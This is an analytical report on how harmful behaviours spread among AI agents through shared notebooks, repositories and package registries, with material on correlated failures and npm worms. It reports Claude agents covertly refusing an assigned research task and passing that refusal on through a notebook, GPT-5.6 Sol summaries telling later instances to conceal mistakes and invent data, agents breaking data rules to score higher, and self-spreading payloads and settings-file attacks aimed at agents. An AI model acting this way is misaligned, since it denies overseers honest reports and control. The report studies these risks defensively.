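The search is good evidence that openly contagious messages did not take over Moltbook. It is much weaker evidence about quieter kinds of copying, because the keywords picked out posts containing requests to share them or attempts to change an agent's instructions. If agents had copied a useful trick from one another without such a request, the search would probably have missed it.

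Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited threat", and Anderson reads their results as showing that the risk is easy to mitigate for now. Two of their reasons are that a mind virus is expensive for an attacker to develop and often unnecessary, because compromising one agent in a team gives the attacker access to the machine they all share. Neither reason applies to a bad habit that starts by accident, since nobody has to develop it or choose it over another method.

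### Doubts in a shared notebook

Harmful behaviour seems to have spread between agents at Anthropic without anyone designing a payload. The company's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers of its own models, covers the case in a chapter on failures of its safety processes. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to a monitor but make a model misaligned, so that it could study such data in a controlled setting. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring system. The researchers mostly looked at the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

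One agent became uneasy about the task, noting in its reasoning that it was in effect optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents made the same choice.

The agents kept submitting datasets, and the scores looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents. *Deviant Machines* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's document, give the same general account.

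Mowshowitz thinks the agents' reluctance was understandable because Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned. He mainly objects that they didn't openly say they were refusing. Nobody outside the experiment was harmed, but a decision to skip a slow security test could spread between agents in the same way, and the scores might look just as normal.

The case doesn't prove that the notebook caused the later refusals. All the agents were versions of Claude with the same assignment, so some might have developed the same doubts on their own. A comparison with agents that had no access to the notebook would help separate the two explanations, but none of the three accounts mentions one. Copying is still plausible, because other agents behaved similarly after one agent recorded its decision.

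Harmful behaviour can also spread very easily through a shared notebook. Agents use it to record decisions for other agents, so w is high, and entries take effect without a merge, so m is close to 1. With w = 0.9, m = 1 and ten readers, R would exceed 1 if only 12% of them adopted what they read. Repositories usually have more barriers to spread, but teams that keep an unreviewed notes file for their agents remove most of them.

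### Whether the text has to ask for copies

The best reason for optimism is that mind viruses seem easy to spot. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents soon stopped passing on a payload unless it contained an explicit and central request to spread it. The warning paragraph describes exactly this kind of request, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. Many payloads were also written in a strange, mystical style, with talk of resonance and awakening, which should stand out in a file about how to run the tests.

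A shortcut that looks useful may spread without a request to copy it. Such a request raises w in the formula because agents otherwise have little reason to repeat an ideology, but they have a good reason to repeat a trick that helps them finish their work. The invented company's line about certificate checking contains no such request, so the warning paragraph would not apply to it. The distraction that made agents forget a mind virus would not protect them either, because the shortcut is part of the task.

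An agent that copies code adopts it and writes it in the same step. When an agent reproduces an insecure function, as agents did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, its ordinary work leaves a new copy in the repository. So w is close to 1, and if m is 0.9, the number of flawed copies grows as long as each copy leads to slightly more than 1.1 further copies. Pasted code also keeps its content better than an idea that each agent restates in its own words.

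The number of later tasks that call for similar code limits this kind of spread. Few agents will need to find a free location on a smart card, while many may need to connect to a server. Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. An agent that finds ten insecure functions is perhaps more likely to follow the pattern than one that finds a single example, but it still adds only one function. After a while, the flaw can spread no faster than suitable new tasks arrive.

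Some evidence suggests that agents leave each other influential text without being told to. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's agents used a repository as a message board across training samples, the individual attempts that a model makes during training. It also reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when a summary replaced a conversation that had become too long, some instances included instructions in the summary to conceal mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being open about it "only if asked". The instructions "were often followed". OpenAI hypothesises that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. If so, the model already leaned towards concealment before it read the summaries. A summary also passes from an agent to its own continuation, so this is weaker evidence of spread than a note to a different agent would be.

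The failed attempts to defeat the warning paragraph are weak evidence for the same conclusion. One payload from that search had about a 5% chance of spreading a single step, and its wording about spreading was much subtler than that of the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method was unlikely to produce subtle mind viruses, and that they cannot rule out one that works without mentioning its own spread.

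The reply is therefore plausible, but it has not been demonstrated over several steps. The experiments on insecure code stopped after one agent had copied the flaw. The notebook case involved several agents and no reported request to copy, but it had no comparison group. The long chains measured so far all relied on payloads optimised to spread. For those payloads, R is probably well below 1 wherever agents run a resistant model or are given a short warning. For an ordinary shortcut in a busy repository, R could be above or below 1 on the available evidence. An experiment could test this by putting such a shortcut in a realistic project, having a long series of agents work on the project with their contexts wiped in between, and counting how many later agents use the shortcut in files where it did not appear before.

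## Why copies of one model tend to fail alike

A bad line in a shared file does little damage if only a few of the agents that read it act on it. Whether it causes ten failures or thousands depends largely on how similarly the agents respond. This is true both when the line triggers many agents directly and when the behaviour spreads from one agent to another.

### The same model in the same situation

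A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program running the model picks one based on those probabilities. An agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold, the program that decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. Agents with the same weights, scaffold and context have nearly the same probabilities at each step, so if one option is much more likely than the rest, almost all of them choose it.

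A shared codebase makes agents' contexts more alike, because agents in one repository load the same instruction files and find the same functions when they search. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent writing tests for another agent's program may pick up the other agent's misunderstanding from the code and then write tests that confirm the error. Two agents on the same model may also misunderstand a task in the same way even if neither reads the other's work.

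Identical agents still differ from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Success rates varied even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely option. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the server's load slightly changes the calculation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) credits this finding to He and Thinking Machines Lab. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero.

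This randomness does not make failures independent. Suppose that in a context x each agent fails with probability p(x), and that the agents' random choices are independent of one another. Two agents in the same context both fail with probability p(x)². Averaging this over all contexts and subtracting the square of the average failure rate, p̄, gives the variance of p(x). The correlation between two agents is therefore

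$$r = \frac{\text{Var}[p(x)]}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

The correlation between agents' failures is zero only if every context is equally likely to make an agent fail. The rare trigger from the earlier example, which gave each agent a 10% chance of failing on one day in 100, produces a correlation of 0.1, even though 90% of the agents don't fail on the bad day.

Rates of misconduct can be low. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Only ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, but those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Most agents therefore didn't take a shortcut that would have raised their scores. At the same rate of about 3%, roughly 300 of 10,000 agents would still break the rules.

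### What Anthropic's agents did alike

Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that they often act the same where people would act differently. In its multi-agent experiments of August 2026, a group of 30 agents running one model started building a game at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in version control) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents could have chosen almost any name, but two picked at random from the 30 would have had at least a 35% chance of sharing one.

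In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to each other, but the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players gain by betraying a partner but do better overall if everyone cooperates, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed their partners at the same time.

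Agents do no harm by choosing the same story title, but similar choices can cause problems when they depend on the same limited resource. In the job-queue experiment, agents flooded the system by asking for a slot many times a second, which might have worked for one agent if the others had not done the same. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it says that whether this works depends on the model and how people prompt it.

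These examples are striking, but they are not measurements. Anthropic reports no human comparison group, and the agents had unusually similar starting points. It expects more variety in real use, because agents will have different contexts and will not all be Claude. That is more reassuring for agents across the internet than for a single company's agents, which may well run on one model and load the same files.

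### Independently written programs

Long before language models, software engineers had reason to doubt that people working separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task, and a vote among the programs decides each output. This works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

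Each of the programs gave correct results on more than 99% of a million random tests, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 126. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision.

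In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent products and a range of models, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common error was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, not much less than the 65% for pairs from the same product.

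### Shared errors across companies

Agents from different companies might have less in common on other kinds of task. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models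 also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It measures how similar their mistakes are, so it doesn't mean that when one model fails, another fails 60% of the time. Similar mistakes matter for shared code because an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit identical copies of it. They also make a second model a weaker check on the first. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, since a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

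### The monoculture argument

People who worry about many organisations relying on one algorithm often compare it to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. That comparison concerns rare shocks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

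In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it could often hire its own first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one is better on average than the second choice. The second firm can therefore do better with an independent ranking, even if that ranking is slightly less accurate.

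Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm should use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires on average if neither used it. Their proof assumes the advantage of first choices just described, and that a firm does better when a rival that hires before it is less accurate.

Most coding agents aren't competing for the same candidate, so this result applies mainly to cases like the job queue. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in one class of markets monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The crop comparison and the point about incentives are more relevant to the claim about shared code. A company that picks the best coding model has no reason to consider the harm that comes from everyone else picking it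 too.

### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that a measurement of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. Raghavan also co-wrote the monoculture argument, and Nikhil Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions correctly and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%. A baseline that uses only these scores predicts that the two will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. The actual figure is 82%, even if their errors on each question are independent. Agreement can also exceed the baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

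Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a baseline that allowed for difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and on Helm some of it became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

The measured excess agreement also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, it fell to the level of noise, and it came back as they added models from other companies. If the data cover only similar models, a weakness they all share looks like a hard question. Likewise, a company whose agents all run on one model can't tell from its own records whether a task is hard in general or only for that model.

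On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not settle whether the models share weaknesses or the same questions are just hard for all of them. The result was clearer on the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two groups that seemed to match their developers rather than the subjects they were good at. From this, Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists.

Despite this objection, most of the danger attributed to shared code remains. A thousand agents that fail on the same task do the same damage whether the task is hard for every model or only for theirs. In the formula for r, Var[p(x)] measures these differences in difficulty. Knight and Leveson argued likewise that joint failures of their programs matter in practice, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because using several models helps if only one of them has the weakness, but not if all of them would fail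 the task.

### Telling a shared trigger from spread

When many agents fail in the same way, they may share a weakness in their model, have read the same bad text, or have copied one another. Social scientists have a similar problem explaining why friends behave alike. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. The paper shows that records of who knew whom and who did what generally can't separate influence from hidden similarity without strong assumptions. Copies of one model are an extreme case of similarity. Agents in one repository also share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls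 environmental confounding.

Investigators have an advantage with agents because they can log what each one reads and rerun it. The easiest evidence to get is timing. If one file is the trigger, failures should begin soon after someone adds the bad line, in every part of the project that loads the file, and new failures should stop once the line is removed. If the behaviour spreads from agent to agent, one should show it first and others later, in successive generations. The CDC's lesson on outbreaks treats a lone case about one incubation period before the rest as a possible source. For agents, the incubation period is the time between one agent taking up a habit and another reading what it wrote. That might be minutes in a busy folder and weeks in a quiet one, so the generations would overlap and the pattern could be hard to read. If failures begin on the day a company changes its model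 and the files have not changed, that suggests the model is responsible.

The order of reading and writing is more informative. For each affected agent, an investigator can list what it read before it first misbehaved and who wrote that text. If an agent misbehaved before reading anything by an affected agent, copying can't explain its case. If every affected agent had read the original line and none had read a copy, the line is probably a shared trigger. Even an unbroken chain of reading and writing doesn't prove that the behaviour spread, because an agent may read a bad example and then make a mistake it would have made anyway.

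To rule this out, the investigator needs agents that never saw the file. In an invented example, agents on the same model, doing similar work, switch off certificate checks in 2% of tasks if they have seen neither the original line nor any copy, 20% if they have read only another agent's copy, and 30% if they have read the original. The 2% is the model's own tendency. The 18-point increase among agents that read only a copy is the effect of the copies, which is evidence of spread. If those agents had also been at 2%, the original would have been acting as a shared trigger. The comparison is fair only if the groups have similar tasks, so it is best to assign agents to the groups at random.

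Replaying old runs can provide the same comparison after an incident. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of an agent's run and measures how the range of outcomes changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete or neutralise a single event and continue from there. An investigator could remove the suspect line and restart each agent from just before the point where it read that line. Because identical runs differ so much, the investigator would need many replays both with and without the line.

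### What mixing models would and would not buy

A company could divide its work among several models. If it splits the work evenly among k models, the average correlation between two agents in a large fleet is about

$$\bar{r} = \frac{r_{\text{same}}}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) r_{\text{different}}$$

where the two terms on the right use the correlations for pairs on the same model and on different models. With illustrative values of 0.1 and 0.04, three models bring the average down to 0.06. For the earlier fleet of 10,000 daily runs, the standard deviation falls from about 100 failures to about 77. Adding more models can never bring it below 63, because the failures that different models share remain.

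Another way to use several models is to give them the same task and take a vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures when the programs came from at least two models, and 24% when one model wrote all five. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and ordinary testing is most likely to miss these cases.

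Voting also removes unusual errors but keeps common ones, which are the kind that could make many agents fail at once. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs per million, compared with 387 for single programs, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, probably because at least two members had made the same mistake.

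Mixing models also has drawbacks. A company may have to use weaker models alongside its best one. In the same experiment, none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the initial screening failed on any of the million inputs, so adding other agents could not have improved on them. In a shared repository, each added model also raises the chance that an agent will be misled by a bad line and copy it elsewhere, even if the others would have ignored it.

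Using different models probably helps most against wording that affects some models and not others, such as the mind viruses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and other models passed on. It should help less against plain instructions in a shared file, which models from several companies follow, or against insecure code, which all five models tested by Sun and colleagues copied. If only one model has a weakness, splitting the fleet evenly among three models would limit the failures to a third of the agents. In a fleet of 10,000, more than 3,000 agents could still fail, enough to cost $1 billion if each failure costs about $300,000.

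## How far a change to a widely used package reaches

A single bad release of a popular package can affect many companies within hours, because thousands of companies that may have nothing else in common use it. One company's agents, by contrast, can damage only the systems they have access to.

### From the maintainer to the machine

Most shared JavaScript code comes from npm, a public package registry that GitHub runs. A package's maintainers, the people with the right to publish it, can upload a new version with one command. Other projects list the package in a configuration file, usually with a range of acceptable versions. When someone next installs one of these projects, the installer picks a version from that range and downloads it, along with the packages it depends on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) points out that npm does not require a package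 to have a public repository. People who review a project's repository may therefore never see the code its users install.

Much of this installing happens without anyone watching. Build systems, which compile and test a project when its code changes, often reinstall its packages each time. Bots such as GitHub's Dependabot open pull requests that move a project to newer versions. Agents also install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's, according to figures from the security company Bloom cited in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). Bloom sells protection against bad packages, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

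### Running the code and reading it

A new release can affect a dependent project through its code or through its text. Code takes effect when a machine runs it, whether or not an agent has read it or agrees with it. For years, npm by default let packages run a script during installation with all the permissions of the person installing them. A JavaScript package also has the same access as the application that loads it.

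Text has a much narrower reach, because it takes effect only if an agent reads the package's code, documentation or instructions and then works differently. Agents usually call a package without opening its files. Most would probably never load an AGENTS.md file inside a package, because it sits among the installed dependencies, far from the code they are editing. Many installations also happen where no agent is working. The security company Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis of an outbreak described below, estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' machines. Most of the others were on build systems.

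Suppose agents are working on a quarter of the machines that install a package, one in ten of these agents opens the changed text, and one in five of those that open it acts on it. The text then changes an agent's behaviour on one machine in 200, while the code can run on nearly all of them. These numbers are illustrative, and the real gap could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

Documentation is probably the kind of text that influences agents most, because they read it to learn how to use a package. If the official example for connecting to a server switched off certificate checking, agents at many companies might copy it into their own programs. A malware scanner would probably not flag the example.

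### A few packages under most of the others

Zimmermann and colleagues measured a package's reach by counting the packages that depend on it, directly or through others. In April 2018, the npm registry had 676,539 packages, and the average one reached about 230 others. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 packages, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. An attacker who took over the accounts of 20 well-chosen maintainers could have reached more than half of all packages.

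Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.08 million npm packages, drawn at random from a list made in September 2023. Of these, 61.3% depended on at least one other package, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. The study found 2.15 million cases of a vulnerability in a package's dependencies, and 23 of about 1,500 vulnerabilities accounted for half of them. This measures the concentration of known flaws, which is not quite the same as reach, but a flaw can only recur that often if a great many packages depend on the faulty one, directly or indirectly.

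In Python, *PyPitfall* (2025) traced the dependencies of 378,573 packages and found that they came from only 57,767 distinct packages. The most common, a packaging tool called setuptools, appeared more than 7.3 million times among roughly 48 million entries. (A package counts again each time it appears in a different chain of dependencies.)

Languages differ in how many packages a project receives indirectly, as dependencies of the packages it lists. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects in each of ten package systems. Java projects using the Maven registry listed 5.4 packages on average and received another 74.9 indirectly. Python projects listed 4.2 and received only 6.1 more. The averages are rough because each covers only 50 projects, but a Java developer is clearly more likely to be running a package that nobody on the team has heard of.

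All these figures show how far a change could spread. In practice, a bad release affects fewer projects, because some accept only older versions and some never run the faulty code.

### The epidemic threshold

Concentration matters for spread as well as for reach. Consider an undirected network, in which a behaviour can pass either way along any link. Let k be the number of links that a node has. Let λ be the rate at which an affected node passes the behaviour along each link, divided by the rate at which it recovers. In a standard model, where nodes connect at random and can be affected again after recovering, the behaviour can keep spreading only if λ is above the epidemic threshold:

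$$\lambda_c = \frac{\text{mean}(k)}{\text{mean}(k^2)}$$

The square appears because links tend to lead to well-connected nodes. A node with 500 links is 250 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a node with two. A node reached this way has, on average, mean(k²)/mean(k) links, and it passes the behaviour on to about λ times that many others. The behaviour keeps spreading when this product, which corresponds to R, is above 1.

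In a network of 1,000 projects where 990 have two links and ten have 500, the mean of k is (990 × 2 + 10 × 500)/1,000 = 6.98. The mean of k² is (990 × 4 + 10 × 250,000)/1,000, or about 2,504, so the threshold is 6.98/2,504, or about 0.003. If the same links were shared equally, every project would have 6.98 links and the threshold would be 1/6.98, or about 0.14. A behaviour with λ = 0.01 would soon die out in the equal network, but in the network with hubs each affected project would pass it to about 3.6 others on average.

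The example exaggerates somewhat. There are so few small projects to connect to that the ten hubs can have 500 links each only if many of those links run between the same pairs of hubs. But a few very large hubs can bring the threshold close to zero in more realistic networks too.

### Why dependencies run one way

Package dependencies are directed, because changes flow only downstream, from a package to the projects that use it. A bug in an online shop's own code does not travel back into the packages the shop installed. The undirected formula assumes that a hub can both pick up a behaviour and pass it on through every link. A package with 500 dependents and no dependencies can pass a behaviour along 500 links but can't pick one up through any of them. Several of npm's most popular packages are close to this, since they are tiny or depend on nothing else.

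If nothing downstream can change the packages it depends on, every chain of dependencies ends. A bad release may still reach a huge number of projects, but it acts as a shared trigger, so the epidemic threshold doesn't apply.

In that situation, thousands of systems can fail after a single agent makes a mistake. That would be harmful, but many agents would fail together only if many of them also chose the bad package, accepted the update or copied the faulty code. Copies of one model might well choose the same package, since Anthropic's agents often chose the same names and projects.

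A bad release can spread when someone who installs the package can also publish others. Suppose it reaches 200 machines, and one in 100 of them can be used to publish three other packages, each with a similar number of users. One bad package then leads to 200 × 0.01 × 3 = 6 more. Three is a cautious figure, because the average npm maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages in 2018.

Malicious code can use this loop directly. An agent that reads a package's text can also close the loop if it has permission to write to another package and repeats what it read there. But if text takes effect on only one machine in 200, the 6 falls to 0.03, even if every such agent writes the behaviour down. A package would then need about 6,700 users of this kind for its text to spread to one further package on average, and each later package would need as many to keep the chain going. The largest packages have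 far more users than that, but most have far fewer.

A loop can also sustain spread that neither of its parts could sustain alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a synthetic example with two classes of agent. The behaviour dies out within each class alone, but when it can pass between them, the overall reproduction number is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what persists between sessions reduces that number to 0.381.

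### The Shai-Hulud worms

In September 2025, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to others) called Shai-Hulud showed how well malware can spread from packages to their maintainers and then to more packages. When someone installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to that person's other packages and released new versions of them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, put the number of compromised packages at over 500.

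GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how the outbreak ended. The company learned of the worm on 14 September, removed the infected packages and blocked any new upload that contained recognisable traces of the malware. The block stopped the worm from publishing itself again with keys it had already stolen.

A second version appeared on 24 November and took over 796 packages with a total of more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). It published stolen secrets in new GitHub repositories, which let researchers track it. ITPro reported that about 1,000 of these repositories appeared every half hour, and Wiz eventually collected more than 30,000. Two packages caused over 60% of the infections, so removing them early would have prevented most of the damage.

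The second outbreak slowed within a week to tens of new repositories a day, but then over 200 more appeared in about 12 hours. At that point, more than 60% of the npm keys that the worm had leaked still worked. Removing infected packages had ended the rapid growth, but attackers could still use the working keys to start again.

Elastic, a software company, was one of the victims. Its build system ran the worm because of an indirect dependency, and the malware published data from that system. Elastic contained the problem and found no effect on its customers. Wiz's records include about 12,000 distinct descriptions of infected environments. The outbreak would have counted as a catastrophe only if the average loss per environment had exceeded $80,000, and many of the environments were temporary containers on build systems.

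### Miasma and the files that start an agent

The 2025 worms spread almost entirely through scripts that ran during installation. The Miasma worm of June 2026 added another route, aimed at people who use coding agents. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GitHub disabled the repositories after the worm planted malicious files in them. The attackers used previously stolen credentials. A month earlier, the same group had infected a Python package from one of these repositories. The wider campaign had been spreading for weeks, so Miasma was probably slower than the second Shai-Hulud outbreak, though the repositories may have been infected quickly.

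The planted files were settings files for tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Opening an infected repository in one of these tools could start the malware, even if the developer installed nothing. *Config Files That Run Code*, by SafeDep, another security company, found the same launch command in seven kinds of configuration file and counted 121 affected repositories in the campaign.

These settings files often sit next to a project's instruction files. A line in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md reaches the model, which may ignore it, but the settings contain a command that the tool itself runs, in most cases after asking the user once whether to trust the folder. Even a model that refused every suspicious request would give no protection, because the tool runs the command without involving the model. Miasma is therefore an example of the code route, although it targeted coding agents.

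Disabling the repositories stopped further downloads from them but could not clean the copies developers had already made. Developers also needed new credentials wherever the malware had run.

#### A faster successor

In August 2026, a related worm called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in under four hours. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the timeline. The first malicious release, at 09:35 UTC, was a new version of keyv, a data-storage package with about 154 million downloads a week. A public warning appeared at 10:17, npm began removing packages at 10:39, and keyv was back to a safe version at around 11:15. But by then the worm had spread to other publishers, and it was still releasing infected packages at 13:20. Two malicious versions were still available that evening.

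Weekly downloads greatly overstate the number of victims. At its normal rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes that the bad version was current. Most of these downloads were probably of older versions, because the bad release was a new major version, which typical version ranges don't include.

ChainDrop also got past a defence that GitHub had promoted after Shai-Hulud. With "trusted publishing", a project's own release system publishes the package, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account and used the release system in the normal way. The first infected packages came with valid proof of where they had been built. Microsoft found that this worm, too, could plant settings for Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code in its victims' repositories, giving it a second way to spread from developer to developer.

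In October, the same family of malware reached a package from Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for AI agents (Daws, 2026, *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*). *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that researchers noticed the compromise within minutes and that npm removed the bad version.

### What stolen credentials can tell us about agents

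These outbreaks are strong evidence that the package network can spread harm to hundreds of organisations in a few hours, but much weaker evidence that agents would spread it. The malware did the same thing on every machine where it could run, and it spread because it found keys. No model had to read a bad idea, adopt it and write it down for others. Matsuoka warns that malware in a package and text that misleads a healthy model can leave the same record of actions, even though they need different evidence and remedies.

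The worms' speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a bad habit would spread among agents. An agent may ignore what it reads, or it may adopt the habit while working on an application that nobody else installs. A reckless agent also usually has only the access that someone granted it, whereas a program that steals credentials gains more.

An agent can itself start a failure that then spreads through shared code, with no need to persuade other agents. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published the malicious package described earlier without needing a stolen key, and outside systems installed it. Agents that install packages on their own also increase the number of machines a bad release can reach.

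### Pinning, waiting and removal

Developers can protect a project by pinning its dependencies to exact versions. A lock file records the version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer uses those versions until someone updates the file. If a project's lock file predates a worm's release, a normal build would not pick up the infected version. During the Shai-Hulud attack, CISA told organisations to pin npm packages to safe releases from before 16 September 2025.

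Pinning also blocks security fixes. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a project with a lock file will not receive them until someone regenerates the file. The worst policy is probably to pin everything and never update it, which protects a project from new worms but leaves it with flaws that attackers have known about for years.

Delayed adoption is a compromise in which a project accepts new versions only after they have been public for some days, so that others have time to find problems. In ChainDrop, even a one-day delay would have avoided nearly all of the infected releases. GitHub added an optional delay to Dependabot in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had turned the delay on by the end of April 2026, usually setting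 it to seven days.

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default, with an exception for security fixes. This should help much more than the optional version did, but it covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. Tanaka and colleagues checked 9,165 popular repositories and found that only 1,529 had a Dependabot configuration. An agent that installs the latest version of a package directly would bypass the delay, unless the installer enforces its own minimum age for new versions. Microsoft recommends setting a minimum age in npm.

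Delaying the installation of new releases can also stop a worm from growing, even if some machines don't delay. In the example where each bad package leads to six more, the spread stops if more than five in six machines wait until the bad release has been removed, because each bad package then leads to fewer than one more on average. Vaccination can end an epidemic before everyone is vaccinated for the same reason.

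Waiting is useful only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. GitHub scans every new npm version for malware, and a person confirms each finding before the company removes the package. GitHub says people publish over 30,000 packages a day, so a false-alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. The human check slows removal, and ChainDrop spread to hundreds of packages while removals were under way. npm version 12, which GitHub announced in June 2026, intervenes earlier by blocking installation scripts unless the user approves them. Those scripts started 99% of the infections in Wiz's data from November. But malicious code can still run later, when an application uses the package.

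These measures work best against malware that acts quickly and looks the same everywhere. They protect much less against attacks that stay hidden, such as the xz backdoor of 2024, or against honest mistakes. Robinson and colleagues found that half of npm's known vulnerabilities took more than about four years and 11 months to fix, counting from the first faulty release. If a reckless agent switched off a security check in a popular package, the result would be much more like one of these vulnerabilities than like a worm. A delay of three or seven days would probably be too short for anyone to catch it, and the registry would have no malware to remove.

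But a vulnerability causes harm only when somebody exploits it, and maintainers often fix it before that happens. In the same data, about 83% of vulnerabilities had a fix before they became public. The projects still at risk are those that have not installed the fix, including those that pinned the faulty version and never updated it.

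## Monorepos: many agents working in one codebase

Programs in a monorepo usually use the current version of each shared library in the repository, so a change to a library reaches every program that uses it the next time that program is built. A project that uses a public package, by contrast, can wait a few days before installing a new version.

### How a monorepo works

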